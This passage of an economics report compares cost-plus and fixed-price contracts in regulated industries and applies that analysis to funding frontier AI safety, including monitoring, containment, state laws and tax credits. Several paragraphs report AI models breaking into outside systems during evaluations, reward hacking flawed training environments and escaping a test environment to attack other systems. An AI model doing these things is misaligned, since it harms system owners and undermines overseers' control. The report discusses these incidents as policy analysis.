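### How much did politics matter?

In *Economic Efficiency and Political Capture in Public Service Contracts* (2017), Gagnepain and Ivaldi studied the same 49 networks again, this time assuming that the politicians who choose the contract may care about particular groups as well as the public. A fixed-price contract can give the operator's shareholders a profit, while a cost-plus contract allows higher operating costs, part of which goes to employees as wages.

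Right-wing authorities used fixed prices in 68 per cent of their contracts, and left-wing ones in 48 per cent. The difference is larger in the model, where the chance of a fixed price is 0.47 under a left-wing government and 0.84 under a right-wing one. That is an increase of 0.37, but a table in the same paper gives it as 0.46. Both figures come from the version of the model that fitted the data worst of the four tried, so the raw difference of 20 percentage points is probably a safer guide. The operating company made a bigger difference than the party in power. Networks run by Transdev had fixed prices in 91 per cent of their contracts, and those run by Agir in 39 per cent.

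The study's cost estimates favour fixed prices more than those of the 2002 study. Moving an average fixed-price network to cost-plus would raise its operating costs by €2.6 million a year, or roughly a tenth. The total cost to society, including the cost of taxation, would rise by €3.1 million, about the yearly transport budget of a town of 60,000 people. That increase shrinks to €0.9 million if the calculation gives wages and profits the extra weight that politicians seemed to give them. The €3.1 million figure is the appropriate one if the higher operating costs are regarded as waste.

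A simpler regression showed no clear effect. It estimated that costs were 2 per cent higher under fixed prices, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Gagnepain and Ivaldi reject this regression because it fits the data less well than their full model. It is too imprecise to rule out a 10 per cent saving, but the evidence for that saving depends on accepting much of the theory behind the full model.

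In the study, fixed prices cost society less than the theoretically best menu, even though that menu should be at least as good as any contract it could contain. The explanation is again that the menu is best only for an authority that knows no more than the researchers assume. Operators' actual profits were small, so the authorities must have set their fixed prices fairly well, which is hard to reconcile with the study's description of the authorities as unsophisticated.

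The French studies also differ on who chooses the contract. The 2002 study attributes the choice to history, the renegotiation study has operators choose from a menu, and the 2017 study has politicians choose for them. Each model outperformed some alternative in a statistical test, but the researchers never tested the renegotiation model against the political one. All three studies find that cost-plus contracts are more expensive, but they differ on why a city would use them, and therefore on what would happen if a national government told every city to stop.

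### Why did Britain abandon its menu?

Ofgem, which regulates Britain's gas and electricity networks, used a menu of contracts much closer to the textbook one. For the five years from 2005, it asked each local electricity distributor to forecast its capital spending and compared the forecast with an estimate by engineering consultants. The forecast determined the company's contract. The table shows three of the options from Ofgem's *Electricity Distribution Price Control Review: Final Proposals* (2004), with the consultants' estimate set at 100. The last three rows give the company's gain or loss for different levels of actual spending.

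| | Forecast of 100 | Forecast of 120 | Forecast of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending allowance | 105 | 110 | 115 |
| Company's share of any over- or underspend | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Fixed reward or penalty | +2.5 | +0.6 | −2.4 |
| Result if it spends 100 | **4.5** | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Result if it spends 120 | −3.5 | **−2.4** | −3.4 |
| Result if it spends 140 | −11.5 | −8.4 | **−7.4** |

A company does best by forecasting what it expects to spend, as the figures in bold show. If it expects to spend 100 but forecasts 140, it gets a larger allowance but ends up 3.9 worse off than if it had forecast 100.

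Ofgem departed from the standard model in two ways. The model would give the most confident company a fixed price, but Ofgem made it bear only 40 per cent of its costs. The model would also let a company that honestly expected to spend 140 break even, but under Ofgem's scheme it lost 7.4. Ofgem could impose that loss because a distributor can't easily abandon its network and earns money on the rest of its business. A regulator would have to be more generous to a firm that could leave.

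Ofgem later renamed the menu the Information Quality Incentive and extended it to other networks. It dropped the menu from the price controls that began in 2021 because it had come to doubt that such a complicated scheme was producing better forecasts. Ofgem instead based each company's cost share on how confidently the regulator could judge the costs. The share was about 50 per cent where Ofgem had good independent evidence and 15 per cent where it did not.

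The new rule still follows the theory in giving weaker rewards for low cost when the regulator knows less, but it no longer uses companies' choices to reveal their costs. The loss from that change may have been small. In the running example, a menu of two contracts saved only 0.625 on a bill of about 99, compared with the best single contract. A scheme that companies and officials struggle to understand could easily cost more than that.

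### Complex work and the Pentagon

US governments have changed their minds about fixed-price contracts before. According to *Contract Types* (Manuel, 2014), a legal overview for Congress, President Obama declared a preference for them in March 2009. That was 17 years before President Trump's order. In 2011 the Defense Department told its officials to pay particular attention to one kind of fixed-price contract, under which the government and the contractor share cost overruns. By 2014 it was emphasising the use of whichever contract type was "appropriate", especially incentive contracts.

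Officials keep returning to cost-plus contracts because some jobs change after the contract is signed. Bajari and Tadelis's *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (2001) bases its explanation on private construction in the United States, where buyers have no political reason to waste money. In its model, a buyer can pay for a more complete design before work starts, but this is expensive for a complex project. If the design is incomplete, the two sides will have to renegotiate, which is slow and costly under a fixed price because they must agree on a new price for every change. Cost-plus makes changes easy, so the paper concludes that it is better for more complex projects.

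In the running example, a fixed price brings a net gain of $10 million from the firm's effort. Suppose each change to the job causes $4 million of delay and legal disputes under a fixed price and none under reimbursement. The fixed price is then better if the parties expect two changes, but reimbursement is better if they expect three. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the firm's type is high or low, so it gives a different reason for reimbursement from the one in Laffont and Tirole's model, and probably a more important one when nobody has done the work before. In their working paper *Incentive versus Transaction Costs*, Bajari and Tadelis (2000) took the argument further and concluded that a buyer should make the most complex products itself.

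Builders' contracts are only indirect evidence about defence. Harmon and Arnold (2013), in *Choice of Contract Type and Other Policy Initiatives for Reducing Contract Prices*, studied Pentagon purchases and concluded that a firm fixed price is best for producing a weapon with a mature, stable design, because the contractor keeps more of the savings from any improvement it invests in. This fits Bajari and Tadelis's account, since a stable design needs few changes. But Harmon and Arnold based their conclusion on a simulation that they did not check against actual contract costs.

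Harmon and Arnold's findings on services are less favorable to fixed prices. The Pentagon negotiated lower fees for services than for goods, yet large service contractors earned margins similar to those of the big weapons makers. Harmon and Arnold suggest that service firms were making extra profit from private information, particularly under fixed prices, because it is hard to specify a service or measure how well a firm has delivered it. They recommended contracts that share savings and overruns instead. Safety work is much more like a service than like a missile late in its production run.

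Overheads create another problem because a contractor spreads them across all its contracts. If half of its work is at fixed prices and the government reimburses its costs on the other half, the contractor keeps only about 50 cents of each dollar it cuts from head-office costs. A company-wide safety department is also an overhead, so mixed contracts would weaken the incentive to cut it as well as other overheads.

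Cost reimbursement also requires work from officials that they don't always do. Manuel cites a Defense Department audit of 604 contracts, which found that staff had not consistently applied the rules on cost reimbursement in 411 of them. Government watchdogs criticized agencies mostly for choosing a type of contract that risked overpayment, especially if nobody closely supervised the contractor, rather than for using an illegal type.

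### Bonuses that nearly everyone earned

The Pentagon has tried to encourage quality it can't measure with award fees, which are bonuses that officials grant at their discretion. *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains that officials use these fees when they can't devise objective targets for cost, technical performance or schedule. In principle, an award fee could reward care that a cost report doesn't show.

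The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Department of Defense had paid an estimated $8 billion in award fees on the contracts it studied, whether or not the results met expectations. Officials paid a large part of the available fee for work that their plans described as "acceptable, average, expected, good, or satisfactory". Contractors that missed part of a fee often got a second chance to earn it. Some of the criteria for awarding fees had little to do with whether the weapon worked, arrived on time or stayed within budget. The department had not collected the data needed to tell whether the fees improved results.

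If a good contractor earns $9 million of a $10 million fee and a mediocre one earns $8 million, the government spends $8 million or more to create an incentive worth $1 million. The theory of performance pay assumes the regulator will withhold the money after poor work. Officials who must keep working with the contractor may find that unpleasant, and the $8 billion suggests that many did. The GAO's finding does not prove that the fees had no effect, because nobody knows how the same contractors would have performed without them.

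### Did incentives make nuclear plants less safe?

The evidence so far concerns money and doesn't measure whether buses were better maintained under cost-plus contracts. The best evidence on safety comes from American nuclear power, where the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates safety and the states have traditionally regulated electricity prices.

From the late 1970s, many states began to reward utilities whose reactors ran for more of the year and penalise those whose reactors ran for less. When a reactor was shut down, the utility had to buy expensive replacement power. Ordinary regulation let the utility pass that cost on to customers, so the states wanted it to bear a share.

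In a 1991 policy statement, the NRC warned that some of these schemes could give utilities a reason to put off maintenance or keep running a plant that should be shut down. It was most concerned about sharp thresholds and short measuring periods. Suppose a utility loses $10 million if its reactor produces less than 70 per cent of its maximum output in a year. A week before the year ends, output is on course to finish at 70.2 per cent, and an engineer wants a three-day shutdown to inspect a pump. The shutdown would lower the figure to 69.4 per cent and cost the utility $10 million. If the state instead charged $1 million for each percentage point of lost output, with no threshold, the same inspection would cost about $0.8 million.

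The NRC also objected when states based rewards on its own safety ratings. Its inspectors used the ratings to decide where to inspect more closely, and a utility whose rewards depended on them would have a reason to dispute every low rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom raised the same concern about teachers and test scores. In its statement, the NRC warned of this risk but did not report that any plant had become less safe.

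A bigger change in incentives began in the late 1990s, as regulated utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's commercial reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. The new owners kept every dollar they saved and lost revenue for every hour a reactor was down, which moved the cost share towards 1. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change over the same years at reactors that utilities kept. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions by the NRC and workers' exposure to radiation.

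She found no sign that safety got worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved. The reactors also produced more electricity. The result fits the case where care and profit go together, since an unplanned shutdown is both a safety event and very expensive. If a strong reward for low cost always displaced care, as Laffont feared, the sales should have made safety worse.

This evidence has limits. The NRC kept resident inspectors at every plant before and after the sales, so the new owners were never free to neglect what inspectors check. Many buyers specialised in running reactors, and their experience may have mattered as much as their incentives. Most importantly, Hausman could count only events that happen fairly often. No US commercial reactor has had a core meltdown since Three Mile Island in 1979, so the data can't show whether the chance of one rose or fell. An owner might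 prevent the faults that stop production and still neglect a backup system it expects never to use.

### Longer power cuts

In electricity distribution, strong incentives reduced service quality, but only where regulators had not set standards for it. Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka (2010), in *Incentive regulation, service quality, and standards in U.S. electricity distribution*, studied 78 large utilities from 1993 to 1999. Some states still set prices based on each company's costs. Others used price caps and similar schemes that let companies keep savings, and some of those states also set reliability standards.

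Customers of companies under incentive regulation had longer power cuts, though not clearly more frequent ones. A plausible explanation is that a company can save money immediately by employing fewer repair crews, while the number of faults depends largely on equipment it installed years before. If so, seven years of data may not show the full effect of lower investment. The longer power cuts did not appear where regulators had combined incentives with quality standards.

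This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. States did not choose their schemes at random, so part of the difference may reflect the kind of state that adopts standards. Still, both reactor owners and electricity distributors looked after the things that would lose them money if neglected. A reactor shutdown costs the owner a great deal, while a power cut costs the distributor little in lost sales and mostly harms its customers.

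The duration of power cuts is also unusually easy to regulate. Every cut leaves a record and every customer notices it, so duration can be measured more clearly than most kinds of safety work. A regulator can set a standard for it without knowing how many repair crews the company needs.

### Paying for compliance

Two American programmes pay more or less directly for safety or security work. One reimburses contractors and penalises failures, while the other relies mainly on reimbursement.

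Private contractors run most of the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories and clean-up sites. The department reimburses their costs and also pays them a fee, which it can reduce if they fail to protect workers, the public or the environment. Its acquisition rules divide failures into three degrees. The most serious degree reduces the contractor's fee for the period by 26 to 100 per cent, the next by 11 to 25 per cent, and the least serious by up to 10 per cent.

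In February 2014, a drum of radioactive waste burst at an underground repository in New Mexico. Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed it with an absorbent that reacted with the contents. The repository stopped accepting waste for nearly three years. The US Department of Energy cut that year's fee for the company running Los Alamos by about $57 million, roughly 90 per cent of what it could have earned.

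This combination of reimbursement and a penalty is close to what the theory recommends for hidden care. The episode shows that officials will sometimes withhold a large sum, though the Pentagon's record on award fees might suggest otherwise. But the penalty can't exceed the fee, however much harm an accident does, and it applies only to failures that somebody has noticed. This accident happened with the clause in force, but one case can't show whether the clause prevents accidents.

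The Defense Department relies much more on reimbursement for cybersecurity. Since the end of 2017, contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet 110 security requirements. The department treats reasonable spending on them as an allowable cost, usually part of overheads. A contractor whose work is all cost-reimbursement can therefore recover nearly all of this spending, but one with only fixed-price contracts has to include it in its next bid and risks being underbid by rivals that leave it out.

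For years the U.S. Defense Department mostly relied on contractors to report their own compliance, and some reports were doubtful. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity rules in federal contracts. The government had let contractors recover their security spending without checking that the security existed, and a contractor with a fixed-price contract could save money by claiming compliance and skipping the work. The department has since set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which outside assessors examine many contractors.

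The department's 2024 cost estimate for that programme included the assessments but not the security measures themselves, which the department said contractors should already have had in place. A firm that had paid for those measures in 2017 may have lost bids to firms that hadn't. Bidders can compete fairly on the price of compliance only if the buyer checks compliance before awarding the contract.

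Both departments had past failures to learn from when they wrote their rules. The Energy Department knew what a radiation leak looks like, and the Defense Department had seen many stolen files before it drew up its list. Bus deficits, power cuts and reactor faults were also familiar to regulators. None of these cases involves a new kind of harm, where the regulator would have no record of failures to use in writing a standard or grading a penalty.

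## How closely do frontier AI developers fit these models?

The models in the earlier sections assume that the regulator can describe the firm's job. In frontier AI, developers have written many of the existing descriptions themselves, and in 2026 they rewrote several while the work was under way.

### Is there a standard to verify?

OpenAI ranks its models by how much harm their abilities could do. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), one way for a model to reach Critical, the top level for cyber risk, is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI decides how many systems count as "many". It also decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release, as it did for Astra in September 2026. An inspector could not settle either question by measurement.

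The job also changed while OpenAI was doing it. In July 2026, its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code, and began monitoring kinds of training it had not monitored before. A regulator that had agreed a fixed price in June would have been renegotiating it by August. Bajari and Tadelis recommend cost reimbursement for work that changes in this way.

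Some of the new requirements, such as those on whether a test environment can reach the internet, are easy to check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models got into real computer systems during evaluations. An outside evaluator's test environment was connected to the internet when it should not have been, which an inspector with a checklist might have noticed. Anthropic also identified the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task as a problem, which a checklist would not have revealed.

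A regulator could therefore pay for containment much as it would for gas detectors, but it has no comparable standard for alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developer intends.

### Which costs belong to safety?

A regulator can reimburse a developer's safety costs without a finished standard, but it needs accounts that separate safety spending from other spending. This is difficult because much of the work in 2026 served both safety and capability.

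A model learns partly by attempting tasks in training environments, which are programs that set a task and score the result. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to cheat. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments, and in simulations that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its main training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems ranging from cheating to tasks that did not work. A broken task also wastes training, so the company would probably have wanted to fix many of these environments even if it cared only about selling a better model.

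Suppose the freeze cost $30 million, and $20 million of that was worth spending for the product alone. If the regulator repaid the full amount, it would be paying for $20 million of ordinary quality control. To repay only the other $10 million, it would need to know what the developer would have done anyway, which can't be determined from invoices.

Astra raises the same difficulty. OpenAI attributes the model's better behaviour to work ranging from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, to more careful grading in later stages, and these stages also give the model its abilities. Security spending likewise protects the public from a stolen model and protects the developer's most valuable property.

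Monitoring costs are easier to separate. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it monitors, though the figure varies widely between tasks. The regulator still has to choose a price at which to reimburse the computing. Suppose an hour on a chip costs the developer $2, rents for $3 on the cloud market and would bring in $5 from serving customers. Repaying $2 leaves the developer $3 worse off for each hour of monitoring, so even full reimbursement of the accounting cost discourages monitoring. Repaying the market price of $3 still leaves it $2 worse off. If the developer has idle chips, however, the market price gives it a profit of at least $1 an hour and so a reason to monitor wastefully, much like the percentage fees that US purchasing rules ban.

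### What does a pause cost?

OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but neither company gave a dollar figure for its measures in its statement. As the table shows, little of the cost would appear in ordinary accounts.

| Measure in 2026 | Reported size | What the accounts would show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI monitors agents in training and use | About 20% of the computing monitored | Extra computing, if someone meters it |
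| OpenAI pauses one kind of training for models it plans to release | Two weeks | Almost nothing, since staff and chips cost the same |
| Anthropic freezes changes to training environments | About a month | Staff time, as in any other month |
| Anthropic moves product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | About 150 people | The same payroll under another heading |
| Anthropic discards training after signs of cheating | Three days | Three days of computing |

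The engineers' time shows the problem most clearly. Anthropic began the effort in early April, and most teams had met its conditions for returning to normal work by early summer. If each engineer costs $1 million a year, three months of work by 150 engineers comes to $37.5 million, but Anthropic would have paid those salaries anyway. Its product teams paused most new features, so the real cost was what those features would have earned, which nobody knows.

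Delay is even harder to value. Suppose a new model will earn $50 million a day for a year, until a better one replaces it. If the better model is the developer's own, a two-week pause may push back both models. The developer then earns the same money two weeks later, and at an annual interest rate of 10 per cent it loses about $70 million. If the better model is a rival's and its release date is fixed, the developer loses 14 days of sales, or $700 million. The pause and the accounts are identical in both cases, so a developer that expected compensation for the delay would have a strong incentive to claim that it faced the rival.

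In the summer of 2026, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the model's safeguards. Its accounts would show what it spent on that work, but not the sales it gave up by waiting.

If delay is the main cost of care, the choice between a fixed price and reimbursement would make little difference to how careful developers are, because neither covers lost sales. The choice would matter more for monitoring and isolation, which use computing and staff time that a developer could bill for.

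### A pledge that outsiders could not check

Computing power should be one of the easier inputs to audit because machines can count it, but OpenAI's record suggests that counting is not enough. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later.

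About six anonymous people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never got close to 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. According to Tech Brew, a 2026 New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware.

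The pledge left three things open. One of Kahn's sources told him that the team never learned how the company would spread the computing over the four years, so OpenAI might have met the pledge by providing a tiny amount for three years and nearly all of it in the fourth. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, which could allow it to count work done elsewhere in the company. And because the 20 per cent referred to computing secured by July 2023, its share of the company's total would shrink as that total grew. If the total had risen tenfold, OpenAI could have kept its promise with about 2 per cent of the new total. The New Yorker's figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. Kahn's sources did use the July 2023 amount, and by that measure the team received far less than OpenAI had announced.

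The evidence comes from unnamed people describing events in 2023 and 2024, and it doesn't show how OpenAI allocates computing now. But if members of the team could not work out how their employer was counting, a regulator relying on the company's announcements could not have done so either. A regulator that wanted to pay for such a commitment would have to specify the total, the timetable and the eligible projects in advance, and then get access to records of computing use. Even then, it would be measuring the resources spent, and a team can use a lot of computing without making a model safer.

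### Does the developer know its own costs?

In the standard models, the firm knows its type before it signs the contract, but frontier developers often seem to learn theirs only while doing the work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had to examine its research tasks one by one to decide which could safely resume. Anthropic froze its training environments partly to fix known problems and discovered others during the freeze. By the end of August, it still could not restart some high-risk environments because staff had to review them by hand first.

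A regulator can benefit when a firm doesn't know its own costs. In the running example, the fixed price had to be $100 million because a firm that knew its costs were high would refuse anything less. If the firm doesn't know whether its type is 100 or 110, it considers itself equally likely to need $90 million or $100 million, so it will accept $95 million. The regulator then pays no more on average than if it had known the firm's type, and the firm still has the full incentive to save money.

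This works only if the firm stays after learning that the job is expensive, since it then loses $5 million. A large developer could absorb that loss, but it might know more about its costs before signing than it admits. A developer that has just spent a month repairing its training environments knows roughly what the next repair will take, and the regulator doesn't. The regulator also can't tell whether an unexpectedly high cost came from a hard problem or a slow team, so hidden effort remains a problem even where hidden type does not. Comparing developers' costs would reveal little, because there are only a few developers and they are very different.

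### A monopoly or a race?

In the textbook model, the regulator pays a region's only water company because it might otherwise close. A frontier developer's customers can often switch to a rival's model, and a developer that earns billions from its own model will not leave the business to avoid a modest compliance bill. The regulator can therefore order the work without paying for it, though a developer may resist the order because it is afraid of falling behind.

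In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, the company blamed a "collective action problem", in which a developer that paused alone would fall behind the others. Six months later, OpenAI voluntarily slowed its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. Competition evidently does not rule out voluntary pauses, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that nothing guarantees either company will give itself enough time.

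On the earlier figures, a developer that pauses alone for two weeks loses $700 million to a rival that keeps going. If the rival has to stop too, the loss falls towards $70 million. A regulator could therefore cut the cost of the pause by up to $630 million, without paying anyone, by making it apply to every serious competitor. Anthropic made a similar distinction in August between slowing down within one company and slowing down across the field, and called for a lawful and verifiable way to do the latter. Verification would be essential, because each developer would gain by secretly training through the pause. A rival in a country outside the agreement would undo most of the benefit.

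### When a rule covers only one firm

The standard models also assume that the regulated firm does all of the safety work. In AI, one company often builds a general-purpose model and another adapts it, for example into a tool for hospitals. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model this arrangement in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. The regulator announces minimum safety levels, and the companies agree how to share revenue. The developer then chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist that adapts it decides how much safety to add. They find that a weak rule that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe.

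A simple case of their model shows why. Each unit of safety brings in $4 million of revenue, which the two companies split equally, and a company that adds n units spends n² million dollars. With no rule, each company adds one unit, because a second would cost it $3 million and bring it only $2 million, so the product has two units of safety.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to have at least 1.8 units. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist will still bring the product up to the minimum, because that earns it a small profit. The developer gives up a little revenue but saves the whole cost of its own safety work.

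| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit ($m) | Specialist's profit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 for the specialist | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 1.2 for the developer, 2.4 for the specialist | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

Setting a minimum safety level for each company is better than having no rule, even for the companies. A company that adds safety pays the full cost but gets half the resulting revenue, so without a rule both do too little. Each would gladly do more if the other had to as well, and the minimums require both to do more.

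Laufer and colleagues find that the backfiring effect appears in a wide range of cases, provided that without the rule the developer would have done some safety work and the specialist would have made a profit. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds no such effect in a model that has competing specialists and leaves out catastrophic risks. The backfiring effect also depends on customers paying more for a safer product. If they don't, the developer does no safety work even without a rule for the specialist, so the rule cannot reduce it.

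When a regulator pays for safety, the effect depends on who receives the money. If it reimbursed hospitals' software suppliers for making a model safer, the model's developer could leave more of the work to them. The regulator would then be paying for work the developer used to do at its own expense.

### What the law requires, and who pays

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that by early December 2026 states were going ahead with AI regulation without a comprehensive federal law. The main requirements and proposals were as follows.

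| Law or proposal | What it asks of the developers it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI transparency law | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's audit requirement | Independent audits | Audits start in 2028 |
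| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, give the European Commission information and access | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Safety frameworks and incident reports, with outside assessment of the largest developers | In House committees, under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Keep the ability to shut systems down | In a House committee |

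The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), is the most developed of the federal proposals to require audits. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and according to BillTrack50, licensed "independent verification organizations" would assess the largest of them. In November one of its two lead sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported at the end of the month that the full text had not yet been released. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trahan's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

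Other plans are at an earlier stage. Three House members from both parties released an outline of a broader safety bill on 19 November. Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft bill, which would require outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to review developers regularly, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Bills that have not passed by early January will lapse with the old Congress, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

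None of the enacted laws compensates developers for complying, apart from the tax relief available for any business expense. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys the federal bills on frontier safety and lists audits, incident reports and shutdown powers, but no payments. The enacted laws are unfunded mandates, equivalent to a fixed-price contract that pays zero, so they give developers an incentive to skimp on care that nobody sees.

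The penalties that have to offset that temptation vary widely. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own published framework. If that framework called for the two-week pause in the earlier example, breaking the promise would save the developer up to $700 million. The developer could also rewrite the framework, as long as it published its reasons. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion on sales of $40 billion. The penalty in the AI Kill Switch Act falls between these two. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a company that defied an emergency order would owe up to $20 million a day, or $280 million over two weeks.

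A regulator would learn about compliance from the audits in these proposals, but very little about cost. Under the FRONTIER Act, assessors would judge whether a developer's framework does enough to limit catastrophic risk. They might confirm that monitoring covers every agent without learning whether it added 5 per cent or 30 per cent to the computing bill. EU rules require developers to document how much computing they used to train a model, but not how much of it went to safety. A government that wanted to reimburse AI developers would also need the kind of cost accounts that US purchasing rules require from contractors. The hardest part of auditing those accounts would be separating safety work from capability work.

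To decide which systems it covers, the AI Kill Switch Act values the computing used in training at US cloud prices, with a threshold of $100 million. This lets officials estimate a developer's computing costs without relying on its internal prices. A rough estimate is enough for a threshold, but as the chip example showed, a payment at cloud prices could be too low for a developer whose chips are busy and too high for one whose chips are idle.

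### How much of the economics carries over?

Economists who favour applying these models to AI can point out that no regulated industry has ever matched them. Defence contractors spread their overheads across contracts, and French cities could not directly measure how hard their bus operators were trying. The theory's main warnings are that firms may take too little care when paid a fixed price and may waste money when their costs are reimbursed. Regulators in both industries still learned something from the theory because these warnings depend on few facts. The warnings apply equally to companies that train language models.

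Sceptics have a good argument that menus would be hard to design for frontier AI. A regulator needs to know the range of possible costs, the odds of each and how burdensome the firm's managers find effort. Ofgem had decades of records on electricity networks and still gave up its menu. A regulator of frontier AI would have to guess at all three, for work that changed substantially between June and August of a single year. The precise cost shares in the running example would be of very little use there.

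A more basic disagreement is over whether developers need to be paid to comply at all. If every developer would comply without payment, the regulator can order compliance without paying an information rent. The strongest evidence that they would is that several of the rules apply mainly to companies that can afford them. California's heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act uses the same figure for income from a single system, and Anthropic's proposal covers companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research.

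The sceptics' argument is weaker for work that a developer would not otherwise do and that mostly helps others, such as building safety tests for its competitors to use. It is also weaker for smaller organisations, because a university laboratory or a company that gives its models away may have no revenue to pay for an audit and would stop releasing models if it had to buy one. With these organisations, the regulator still has to choose between paying for the work and losing the supplier.

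## Which payments have been proposed for AI developers, and would they work?

Under the laws described so far, AI developers pay for their own safety work. Some researchers and advocates want governments to pay part of the cost, mostly through the tax system. Their proposals differ in what the government would have to observe before paying, and in how much of each extra dollar of safety spending the developer would still pay.

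### A 25 per cent tax credit

In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation began pressing Republicans in Congress to add a tax credit for AI security research to that year's budget bill, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Congress passed the bill that July without the credit. Under the group's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a developer could take 25 per cent of what it invests in AI security research and responsible development off its tax bill. To qualify, it would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings (with redactions where security requires them) and maintain a publicly available risk management policy. Eight areas of research would count, including alignment, protection against unauthorised access, fairness, data privacy and the ways people work with AI. The Treasury and the Internal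 Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit, which would expire after ten years.

Under a credit of this kind, the developer pays 75 cents of each qualifying dollar, so its cost share b is 0.75. The credit is a weak form of cost reimbursement, except that the government isn't buying a finished job. The IRS would check what the developer spent and could ask for the published findings and the risk policy. The developer would receive the credit whether or not any model became safer.

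The group's own example suggests a much smaller benefit. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel imagines a developer with $1 billion of income before tax and $40 million of qualifying research. He calls 25 per cent of the $40 million, or $10 million, the "tax-exempt portion" of the developer's income. Exempting $10 million of income saves only $2.1 million at the US corporate rate of 21 per cent, so the developer would still pay about 95 cents of each dollar spent on the research. The figures below assume a true credit, which is what the proposal describes. A developer with no taxable profit would get nothing from an ordinary credit, so Haykel suggests letting it claim the credit in cash or sell it to another company.

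A 25 per cent credit changes a developer's decision only about research that is worth between 75 cents and a dollar to it for each dollar spent. The developer would fund research worth more than a dollar without the credit, and won't fund research worth less than 75 cents even with it. Suppose Haykel's developer would spend $40 million without the credit and $46 million with it. Of the $11.5 million credit, $6 million pays for extra research. Even if every invoice is for genuine safety research, the other $5.5 million replaces money the developer would have spent on that research anyway, which it can now spend on anything, including more capable models.

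### Last year's spending as a baseline

In Haykel's example, the 25 per cent credit applies to the whole $40 million, and last year's spending determines only whether the developer may claim it. A developer that spent $40 million last year would get nothing for spending $40 million again, but about $10 million for spending one dollar more. It would surely spend the extra dollar, but the rule gives it little reason to go much further. The rule also penalises safety work that comes in bursts. A developer that spent $100 million one year and $45 million the next would forfeit a credit of $11.25 million in the second year.

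Congress could remove this cliff by paying only for the excess over last year's spending, but that would create a worse problem, the ratchet effect again. An extra dollar of research would earn the developer 25 cents this year but raise next year's baseline by a dollar, which would reduce next year's payment by 25 cents. At 10 per cent interest, that loss is worth 22.7 cents today, so the developer would gain only 2.3 cents and bear nearly 98 per cent of the cost.

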